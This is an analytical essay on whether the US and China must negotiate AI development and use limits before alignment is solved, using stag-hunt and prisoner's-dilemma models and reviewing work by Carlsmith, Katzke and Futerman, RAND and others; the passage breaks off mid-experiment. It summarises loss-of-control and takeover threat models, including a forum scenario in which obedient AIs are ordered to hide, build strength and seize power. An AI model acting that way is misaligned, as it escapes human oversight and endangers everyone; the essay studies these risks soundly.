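# Negotiating AI agreements while loss of control still seems likely

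## The argument and where it comes from

Several companies and governments want to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, but nobody yet knows how to be sure of controlling it. One proposed answer is for rival states, above all the United States and China, to agree to hold back development or limit how they use the resulting AI. One argument is that such an agreement will be easiest to reach while each rival still fears losing control of its own AI, and that the chance will shrink once engineers find a reliable way to make AI obey.

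In the simplest case, two states are each building very advanced AI. Neither is sure it can control what it builds, and a system that escaped from either would endanger both, so a treaty that slows both down looks attractive to both. A few years later, one state learns how to make its systems follow orders reliably. Its own AI no longer threatens it, but advanced AI still offers military and economic gains, and the treaty is now an obstacle to getting them. The state would no longer sign such a treaty, and it may look for a way out of the one it has.

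If that story is right, diplomats cannot wait for engineers to make advanced AI safe before negotiating who may use it and for what.

### Terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theory preprint about a ban on building superintelligence, but acknowledge that researchers in the field have no agreed definition.

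Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. If a general orders a swarm of drones to destroy a city and the swarm does so, that is an atrocity but not a loss of control, because the drones did what someone responsible for them wanted.

Controllability is whether the people who build or run an AI system can reliably direct, correct and stop it. A state can own a controllable system without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it owns one, and it negotiates based on what it believes. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about their model, in which states act on how bad they think losing control would be, regardless of how bad it would actually be.

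Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. Engineers might also control a system they don't trust by confining it, and a government with enough confidence in the confinement would stop fearing loss of control just as surely. So in this argument, "reliable alignment" includes any technique that would give a government the same confidence.

### Why obedient AI can still be dangerous

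Intent alignment does not change what the operator wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses this to pose a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it stipulates is capable of disempowering humanity. If the AGI has final goals that conflict with human ones, it has a reason to use that capability. If its goals suit certain people, those people can use it to take control, either covertly or by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders. Giving more people access does not help much, since any one of them could try to subjugate the rest.

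Michael Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the basic danger comes from the power that superintelligence confers and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue. He also thinks that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The timing argument depends only on the weaker claim that a serious danger remains once AI systems obey.

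The United States and China would each still have reason to fear an AI that perfectly obeyed the other. *The Coalition*, an online essay on international agreements, describes even intent-aligned AGI as a terrifying risk to any nation whose opponent has it. The essay expresses hope that the two countries will keep the technology from everyone further behind, much as the United States and Russia tried to stop nuclear weapon technology from spreading.

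Writers on alignment forums have developed this worry into a fuller scenario. In their scenario, the first AGIs take orders, partly because the people who run AGI projects like power and partly because obedience is easier to engineer than good values. Whoever builds one first could in principle stop everyone else from following, but this would probably mean breaking into rival projects' software and then watching the world for new projects, and a botched attempt could end in nuclear war. So the first holder hesitates, and order-following AIs that can improve themselves spread to more states and groups. Eventually somebody tells one of them to hide, build up its strength and take over. Every holder has a reason to give that order early if whoever strikes first wins.

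If a first strike can win outright, it is hard to see why the first holder in this scenario found it so difficult to stop its rivals. The usual answer is that a government may be unwilling to kill many people even if it could win, and that waiting raises the death toll. This seems reasonable, but the scenario still assumes that attack has the advantage over defence in most fields, and people who accept that for biological weapons often reject it elsewhere. The world has so far survived nine states having nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the scenario, though nine is a small number and the scenario gets worse as the number rises.

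### The five premises

With that in place, the argument can run in five steps.

1. Both sides think loss of control likely enough to matter.
2. That belief gives each side a selfish reason for restraint, meaning that it holds back the development, use or spread of advanced AI on the understanding that its rival does the same.
3. Reliable alignment would remove that reason.
4. AI that states can control still needs limits on its use and on its spread.
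5. Rivals must therefore agree on those limits before reliable alignment arrives.

The fifth step is the conclusion, and the other four do not quite establish it. If alignment removes a state's reason to sign a treaty, it also removes the state's reason to comply with one it has already signed. Scholars of bargaining call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want now fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. An early treaty is therefore worth more than a late negotiation only if it creates something that lasts after the fear of losing control has gone, such as inspectors already on site or serious consequences for withdrawing. Doubt that a treaty could do this is perhaps the most serious objection to the argument, because premise 3 itself gives grounds for that doubt.

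### Where the parts come from

There is plenty of spoken and written evidence that the Chinese and American governments worry about losing control of AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to an account on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing. *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes an April 2026 trip to Shanghai and Beijing on which the institute's delegation made loss of control its shared focus. Before an official dialogue planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to share their concerns about loss of control, and warned readers not to expect a treaty. However, a speech commits a government to little, and a think tank's advice is not government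 policy. The argument depends on governments being willing to give something up because of this fear, and that is much harder to document.

The idea that fear gives states a self-interested reason for restraint has better-developed sources. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes there for himself, points out that a state may do best by holding back if its rival will, even without outside enforcement, because catastrophe would be so bad. Roussel and colleagues treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a harm that falls on the developer and the rival alike. They find that a moratorium serves each state's own interest once the perceived harm is large enough relative to the other quantities in their model.

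Leopold Aschenbrenner raised a strong objection in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes in order to dispute it. He wrote that if Washington and Beijing take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good, so the same belief that makes them afraid also tempts them to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a Cold War parallel from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. People who said "Better dead than Red" thought losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war, and officials with that outlook might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than lag behind. Uncertainty could also encourage racing, because a government that cannot tell whether advanced AI is controllable may plan for the case in which it is, where coming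 second would hurt most.

The simplest support for the claim that alignment would remove the reason for restraint comes from a model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The essay argues that when the chance of catastrophe is high enough, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to. When the chance is low, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The essay uses this model to show that agreement is feasible at today's levels of worry. But good alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so under the same model it can turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

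*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes a related argument about which safety problems researchers should choose. Solving the problems that leaders can see brings deployment forward, which leaves less time for the problems they can't see. In both essays, visible safety work removes a reason for restraint. Neither essay establishes whether fear of losing control of their own AI systems is the only concern rivals share. They might also fear an accidental war, or terrorists with access to the same systems, and solving alignment would not remove those fears.

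*The Rival AI Deployment Problem* is an early model of the argument as it applies to limits on AI that states can control. It describes an actor who expects a rival to deploy advanced AI and dislikes the prospect. The actor can accept the deployment, threaten coercion, or reach an agreement beforehand. Such an agreement would include alignment and safety tests and restrict the AI's uses and goals. The restrictions on uses and goals separate the timing argument from the larger family of proposals for a pause.

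Most pause proposals allow the pause to end once development is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, as Roussel and colleagues report it, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, together with strong public support. Carlsmith wants any regime of restraint to include a way to let developers proceed when they meet the standard. The title of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also implies that creation would eventually stop being premature. If the timing argument is sound, an agreement that consists only of a pause would lapse just as each state acquired an obedient and enormously powerful tool. The same treaty would therefore have to include limits on use and spread that stay in force after the pause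 ends. These limits are difficult to draft because a ban on building something is much easier to define and check than a ban on some government uses of it.

### The timing claim

Different authors make different parts of this argument. The fullest statement of the timing claim is a short, undated note in *xarkn's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous writer xarkn. xarkn writes that solving alignment without cooperation is destabilising because "it removes the shared existential risk that was the primary brake on racing". In xarkn's view, a perfectly aligned superintelligence would then be the most dangerous weapon in history, and whoever finished first would have it. xarkn thinks that whether solving alignment is good news depends on whether cooperation came first.

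The note is a few paragraphs long, with no model or historical cases, and one of its ideas is in tension with its conclusion. xarkn says a citizen can be glad that "my country" has nuclear weapons, but with superintelligence has to ask who exactly would control it: the president, the head of a laboratory or some future leader. Almost nobody would be that person, so almost everybody has a selfish reason to want no single actor in control. That reason still applies if the machines obey, and if anything is stronger then. However, the few people who might hold the power are also the people who negotiate treaties.

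*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar claim about timing, but there the chance to agree ends when one side wins the race to superintelligence, because the winner no longer has an incentive to share. The United States and China could agree in advance that whichever of them wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should accept, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more to it than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. The expected share is the same either way, so the comparison depends on diminishing returns. If u(x) is the value a state puts on a share x, with u(0) = 0, the bargain needs u(0.2) to be greater than 0.2 × u(1). A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might not meet this condition.

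In that version, a bargain remains possible because neither state knows who will win, whereas xarkn's argument relies on fear of losing control of AI. Either condition can hold without the other. If both states solve alignment while they are still evenly matched, that fear is gone, but a deal to share the spoils remains attractive because neither knows who will win. If one state pulls far ahead while its systems are still unreliable, it has little reason to share the spoils but strong reason to want more time for safety. A negotiator who assumed the two conditions always occur together could miss a chance for a deal in either case.

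There are also other reasons to negotiate soon. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement holds only while each country would have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that delay makes it more likely that AI hardware will spread and that bottlenecks in its supply chain will loosen, both of which make a halt harder to enforce. These reasons apply whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they hold even if premise 3 is false, though they support hurrying a halt more than hurrying limits on use.

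Someone can accept that obedient AI would be dangerous and still place the agreement after alignment. After readers had debated the forum scenario of many order-following AIs, its author added a hope of this kind. In this hope, leaders talk to a superhuman machine for the first time, think about what their rivals will do with one, and see the danger more clearly than they could from a briefing. They declare a global moratorium on further development and spread, promise to share the benefits so that other governments join, and use their own obedient AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Alignment comes first and makes the agreement possible, because it supplies both the shock that alerts leaders to the danger and the means of enforcement.

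That hope depends on people who have a reason to delay. Those who already command obedient AI would give up power by moving to systems that answer to society at large, and their advantage over everyone else would compound while they delayed.

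## How shared risk changes the incentive to race

The argument's second premise is that fear of losing control gives each rival a selfish reason to hold back. A government with such a reason might still race, because its best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory is the study of choices like this, and much of the debate about AI races is about whether they resemble a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

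### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betraying gets a suspect a lighter sentence whatever the other does, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. Both suspects therefore betray, and both get longer sentences than if they had stayed silent. Promising beforehand to stay silent doesn't help, because a suspect who believes the other's promise still gains by breaking their own.

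In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is better than a rabbit, so a hunter who is sure the other will help hunts the stag. But a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing, so one with serious doubts about the other goes after a rabbit. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both hunt rabbits. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players betray each other.

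A treaty is easier to sustain in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a state mainly needs evidence that its rival is holding back, because that gives it a reason to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state with the same evidence would see a chance to get ahead, so the treaty must also deter cheating.

### One race at three levels of risk

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example of a race between two countries, one country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong case for rushing too, since coming first lowers the risk and leads to a better world if people survive. If the rival is going to hold back, rushing raises the risk of extinction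 from 10 to 50 per cent, and the benefit of a better position if people survive could easily be too small to justify that.

Whether it does depends on how much the country values each kind of surviving world, and Carlsmith puts no numbers on that. The following values are only illustrative. The country values a world order that it leads at 1, an order that its rival leads at 0.2, a shared order at 0.6 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an equal chance of being first. The rival sees the mirror image, so each country thinks its own project slightly safer. The country's expected payoffs are:

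- both hold back: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- it rushes alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
- both rush: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.29
- it holds back while its rival rushes: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

This is a stag hunt. Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back (0.54 against 0.50), and rushing is the best reply to a rival that rushes (0.29 against 0.08). A country loses much more by wrongly trusting its rival (0.21) than by rushing when it could have trusted its rival (0.04). If r is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice only when 0.04r > 0.21(1 − r). This means that r must exceed 0.84, and few governments are that sure of what their main rival will do in secret.

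Suppose the country comes to believe that rushing is much more dangerous, with an 80 per cent chance of extinction if it is first and 84 per cent if its rival is. Rushing while the rival holds back is then a terrible idea, and about 20 per cent confidence that the rival will do so is enough to justify restraint. If instead engineers make good progress on alignment, and the risk falls to 5 per cent for a rush by either country and 1 per cent under mutual restraint, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

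| | Carlsmith's risks | Higher risks | Lower risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if own project is first | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| Extinction risk if rival's project is first | 60% | 84% | 5% |
| Extinction risk if both hold back | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Payoff: both hold back | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.594 |
| Payoff: rushes alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Payoff: both rush | 0.29 | 0.116 | 0.57 |
| Payoff: holds back alone | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.19 |
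| Game | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Confidence in the rival needed for restraint | 84% | About 20% | No amount is enough |

Lower risk weakens the deal in two ways. It makes cheating more tempting, since a country that rushes alone now gets 0.95, compared with 0.594 if both show restraint. It also reduces what the countries gain from a deal. With Carlsmith's risks, mutual restraint is worth nearly twice as much as a mutual race, but with the lower risks it is worth only 0.594 against 0.57. If the risk fell to zero, both would be worth 0.6, and on these values the two countries would have no reason to negotiate restraint.

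### Where restraint stops being stable

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the risk of extinction if a state rushes alone, q the risk if both hold back, and s the value of a shared order, with the state's own dominance still worth 1 and extinction 0. Rushing alone is worth 1 − p and mutual restraint is worth (1 − q)s. Restraint is therefore stable when

p > 1 − (1 − q)s.

With q at 10 per cent and s at 0.6, the threshold is 46 per cent. Carlsmith's figure of 50 per cent is only slightly higher, which is why the country in his example needs so much confidence in its rival.

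The condition includes q because a state must believe that holding back would make AI safer. If a government thinks that rushing carries a 50 per cent risk and that holding back would only cut this to 20 per cent, it should race even against a rival it trusts completely, since 0.8 × 0.6 is less than 0.5. With these values, holding back is the better choice only if it brings the risk below about 17 per cent.

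*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that slower AI development would give alignment researchers more time to work with the systems at each level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long at each level before more capable systems arrive. The paper is answering a common objection to slowing down, which is that alignment researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so a slowdown in AI would slow their work too. It adds that legislation and cultural change take time however good the AI is. The argument about research time seems right, provided that researchers can keep working with advanced systems during the slowdown. A treaty that banned such research would lose part of the benefit.

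Sharing the benefits of AI raises s and lowers the threshold. If the two countries could make a shared order worth 0.8 to each of them, the threshold would fall from 46 to 28 per cent, and with Carlsmith's risks the confidence each needs in the other would fall from 84 to 49 per cent. The value could be that high if power and resources bring diminishing returns, as assumed in the proposal that the winner of the race guarantee the loser a share, because half of everything would then be worth more than half as much as the whole. However, sharing has a limited effect once AI is safe. With the lower risks in the table, a shared order would have to be worth about 96 per cent as much as outright victory before restraint became stable.

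The formula also helps with a dispute in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who thinks that mutual restraint cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The essay replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is, both measured against a world in which neither side builds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance of doom above 10 per cent is enough for restraint to work. In the worked example, extinction would leave the country 0.6 worse off than a shared order would, and victory would leave it 0.4 better off. That is a ratio of 1.5, which would put the threshold at 40 per cent if mutual restraint carried no risk. Ash's figure is right only for a government that thinks it would gain more from victory than it would lose from extinction.

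A commenter on the essay suggests some reasons why a leader might take this seemingly strange view. The winner might gain resources far beyond Earth, and an ageing leader might think that fast progress towards superintelligence would let them live more or less forever instead of dying soon. The essay's author doubts that people in government consider life extension, though company executives might. The commenter expects people in government to start considering it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

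The worked example also assumes that once one country is first, the other's project adds no further risk, which may make restraint look harder than it is. The essay similarly assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Carlsmith points out that two rushed projects could fail for different reasons, so the second would add to the risk from the first.

Suppose both countries finish their projects and the failures are independent. People then survive only if both projects go well, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. The payoff when both rush falls from 0.29 to 0.12, and the confidence needed for restraint falls from 84 to 50 per cent. If the risk of extinction from a mutual rush were above about 87 per cent, the country would do best to hold back even if its rival were certain to rush. Restraint would then be the only equilibrium, and neither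 side would need assurances about the other. So whether a government thinks a second project adds danger may matter as much as how dangerous it thinks the first one is.

### What the published models assume

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Like advocates of racing, it assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. An AI that could overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Only extremely fast progress could give one state such a lead, and that would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Katzke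 and Futerman also expect a race to provoke attacks by the side that is falling behind, and a successful project to give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that states care mainly about survival. In the worked example, a state that cared only about its security would value a shared order as highly as its own dominance (s = 1) and consider domination by a rival as bad as extinction. The condition for stable restraint then simplifies to p > q, so restraint is stable whenever rushing is any more dangerous than holding back. Even if progress on alignment reduced the risks to the lower values in the table, the state would not face a prisoner's dilemma. It would, however, need to be about 92 per cent confident that its rival would also hold back, because the small extra safety from mutual restraint has to make up for the chance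 of being conquered.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about trust. They argue that verification (checks on whether a rival is keeping the agreement) could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1. On the only reading of their table that fits their text, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will do the same.

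How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on how much it loses by racing against a restrained rival, compared with how much it loses by holding back while the rival races. With Carlsmith's risks, the state needs 84 per cent confidence even though mutual restraint is worth nearly twice as much as a mutual race, because racing alone is worth almost as much as mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman can accept weak verification because their table puts racing alone at 2 and mutual restraint at 10. A government that expected to control its own AI would reject those numbers.

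Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and change one payoff at a time.

| Stage of their argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings severe risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

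Shared risks lower the value of a mutual race because it would increase several dangers at once, including AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human influence. They also lower the value of racing alone, because a winner might need to be several generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres first. Mutual restraint becomes more valuable, since states that cooperate could also work together on safety and would be less likely to go to war. These changes turn the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each state does best by showing restraint if it expects the others to do the same.

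Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends heavily on the last change, which adds the benefits of cooperation. After the first two changes, racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3, and they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. The argument could depend less on the benefits of cooperation if it also counted the catastrophic risk of racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count that risk only when both sides race, whereas in Carlsmith's example a country that rushes alone also runs a 50 per cent risk, which makes restraint worthwhile. They also warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so their matrices cannot show how much confidence a state needs.

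Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think this certainty is unrealistic, because one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. Carlsmith warns that expecting a race can help bring one about, because in a stag hunt each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. This is a good reason for leaders to avoid calling a race inevitable, but a weaker reason for a state to hold back first and hope its rival follows, given what it loses if the rival doesn't.

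*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, presents a model that can produce either game, although its title names only one. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

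A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt if c is greater than g. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, then g is 2.4, and restraint can be stable only if c is greater than 2.4.

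Their payoffs also imply that a country should hold back only if its confidence that its rival will do the same is greater than g/c. If the rival accelerates, the cost falls on both countries anyway, so holding back avoids nothing and loses g. If the rival holds back, doing the same avoids c but gives up g. A country therefore needs near certainty when the cost is only slightly larger than the gain, but just over 20 per cent confidence when the cost is five times the gain. The worked example shows the same pattern, although the two models are built quite differently.

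In Abraham and colleagues' model, c covers loss of control, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers. Reliable alignment would lower c but not to zero, so it would turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma only if the remaining c fell below the gain from being first.

They also study a race over many rounds, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country earns more when both keep to the baseline pace than it would by accelerating alone, restraint can be stable even when g is greater than c, so long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. But accelerating could well earn more in the meantime, since better AI products bring in more revenue. In that case restraint is hardest when AGI is far off, because revenue is then most of what is at stake in each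 round. With g at 2.4, c at 4 and an extra return of 0.2 per round for accelerating alone, restraint is stable only if the chance of AGI in each round is above about 11 per cent. Because that chance is fixed within each race, these results compare different races and do not follow one race through time. Still, they suggest that rivals who both fear AGI may have little interest in a deal while it seems distant.

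In all these models, states have the same information and roughly the same view of the danger. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and private information among the factors they leave out. Uncertainty about the size of the risk can change the bargaining considerably, but even governments that feel sure of their estimates may not fit the models.

### States that would race anyway

Suppose one country believes that its own project carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, while still putting the risk from its rival's project at 60 per cent and from mutual restraint at 10 per cent. Rushing alone is now worth 0.80 to it and mutual restraint 0.54, so it will rush however much it trusts the rival. The rival may still hold Carlsmith's original estimates and be willing to hold back, but it will rush too if it sees what the first country believes. The more confident country therefore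 decides the outcome for both. Each could think its own project much safer than the other's, though they can't both be right. The confident country still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, which is worth 0.44 to it, so it might accept a deal with penalties for breaking it.

Believing that a rival's project is safer rarely leads a country to give way. With the illustrative values, a country should let a rushing rival win only if its own project is less than one fifth as likely as the rival's to end safely. A government would have to be very pessimistic about its own engineers to believe that.

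Other governments might fear defeat as much as extinction. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. It therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. They contrast this reasoning with that of the physicist Arthur Compton. When scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

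Officials with the "Better dead than Red" outlook go further than the American government in that example, because they rank defeat below death. In the worked example, restraint remains stable even if the country values a rival-led order at −1, far below extinction, because mutual restraint is still worth 0.54 and rushing alone 0.50. The condition for stability doesn't include the value of defeat, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same in its own model. However, the confidence the country needs in its rival rises from 84 to 92 per cent with Carlsmith's risks, and from about 20 to 35 per cent with the higher ones.

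But officials who think this way would probably also dislike sharing power with the enemy. If they valued a shared order at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the threshold for stable restraint would rise from 46 to 64 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk of extinction would no longer be enough to sustain it. An agreement with such a government would have to be more a guarantee that each side will be left alone than a partnership.

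In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who drew that Cold War parallel, expect governments with these attitudes to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, rather than relying on mutual restraint. Rivals have a reason to interfere whether or not a state keeps control of its AI, because losing control endangers every state and keeping it leaves the rivals at that state's mercy. A credible threat of sabotage makes rushing alone less attractive and would help keep restraint stable. But the option of sabotage can also make things worse. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and finds that both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

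The hardest case is a government that dismisses the risk altogether and believes that p and q are both zero. It values rushing alone at 1, and mutual restraint and a mutual race at 0.6 each, so it gains nothing from a deal. If it also thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it values a mutual race at 0.68 and would refuse mutual restraint even with perfect verification. As Carlsmith notes, the situation is then neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, because one side prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. A rival that fears extinction would still do better to rush than to be left behind, and would end up with 0.29, when it could have had 0.54 if both sides had shared that fear.

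## Whether uncertainty about control helps or hinders agreement

Real governments are unlikely to have estimates as definite as the ones in those examples. Nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody can count how often people lose control of it, and a minister may have only a vague sense that something could go badly wrong. A state that isn't sure it can control its AI has a reason to be careful, which may help diplomacy. But two governments can be uncertain about control in quite different ways, and some of these make a deal harder.

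### Agreed, unknown and disputed risks

If both governments have strong evidence that rushing is very dangerous, the case for a deal is clear, because neither needs much confidence in the other. Suppose instead that they have almost no evidence, and each gives equal odds to a risk of 5 per cent and a risk of 95 per cent. A government that weighs its options by their average results will act as if the risk were 50 per cent, which is barely above the 46 per cent at which restraint became stable in the earlier worked example. It would act the same way if it were certain that the risk was 50 per cent, so the uncertainty itself doesn't make it more cautious. Admitting ignorance affects its caution only by raising or lowering its average estimate, so an official who had assumed that AI was safe becomes more careful, while one who had assumed that it was deadly becomes less careful.

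Governments may plan for the worst case rather than average over possible outcomes. A government that does this will favour restraint if it most fears an AI that nobody can stop, and racing if it most fears a rival that can control its AI.

Governments can also disagree about the risk even when they have the same evidence, and one that thinks its own project is fairly safe may rush however much it trusts the other. According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, rivals can read the same uncertainty so differently that one side's reasonable hedge looks like aggression to the other. For example, a state might build a huge data centre in case talks fail, and its rival might conclude that the state never meant the talks to succeed. The essay adds that generals, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians read the uncertainty differently even within one government.

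### The veil of uncertainty

The best-known argument that uncertainty helps people agree comes from the theory of constitutions. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked how people with conflicting interests could agree unanimously on rules. According to *Rules for Non-Radicals*, Econlib's review of their book *The Reason of Rules*, people choosing rules can't be sure how those rules will affect their own position, which leaves more room for agreement.

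According to another Econlib article, Buchanan's standard example is liability for accidents. People don't know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so they have a selfish reason to want a rule that treats both parties fairly. The longer a rule will last and the more cases it covers, the harder it is for anyone to tell whether they will gain from it.

This "veil of uncertainty" differs from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Buchanan assumes that people use everything they know about themselves but are still unsure how a rule will affect them.

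The political scientist Oran Young applied the veil of uncertainty to international negotiations. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asks why states manage to build institutions for some cross-border problems but not for similar ones, and answers with a model of "institutional bargaining" that draws on Brennan and Buchanan. But Young doesn't rely on the veil alone. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he gives leadership a critical role in whether such bargaining succeeds. The Econlib review also leaves open whether uncertainty is enough to produce unanimity.

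The veil of ignorance depends on people not knowing which role they will have. That fits a race in which neither state knows who will win, so a promise to share the gains could appeal to both. It doesn't fit uncertainty about control nearly as well. Drivers who don't know which of them will cause an accident have a reason to agree on fair liability. Not knowing whether their brakes work gives them a reason to slow down, but no particular reason to be fair to each other.

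Suppose two states are negotiating limits on what the winner of the race may do with its AI. Without limits, winning is worth 1 to each state and losing is worth 0.2. With limits, the result is worth 0.7 to both, whoever wins. A state whose chance of winning is w expects 0.2 + 0.8w without limits, so it should accept limits if w is below 62.5 per cent. Both should therefore accept if neither's chance of winning reaches that level.

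The model can also include a probability L that the winner loses control of its AI, leaving both states with nothing. This multiplies both sides of the comparison by 1 − L, so whichever side was larger stays larger. In this model, fear of losing control does not strengthen the case for use limits unless the limits make loss of control less likely.

This complicates the timing argument, which relies on fear of losing control to secure limits on use as well as a slowdown. Negotiators could put both in one treaty, so that a state could not have the slowdown without accepting the use limits. But a state confident of winning would then have to want the slowdown enough to accept limits that it expected to bind mainly itself.

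Uncertainty about whose AI will escape control first can help states agree. Each state might be the source of an accident or its victim, so each has a reason to accept fair rules on warning others and helping to contain the damage. States adopted conventions on nuclear accidents in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, and similar conventions for AI would place little burden on their members.

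### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Laboratory games about climate change give reasons to doubt that uncertainty helps. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed games in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) and related work, they found that players cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it.

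A follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), measured how much uncertainty it takes. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg to play in anonymous groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

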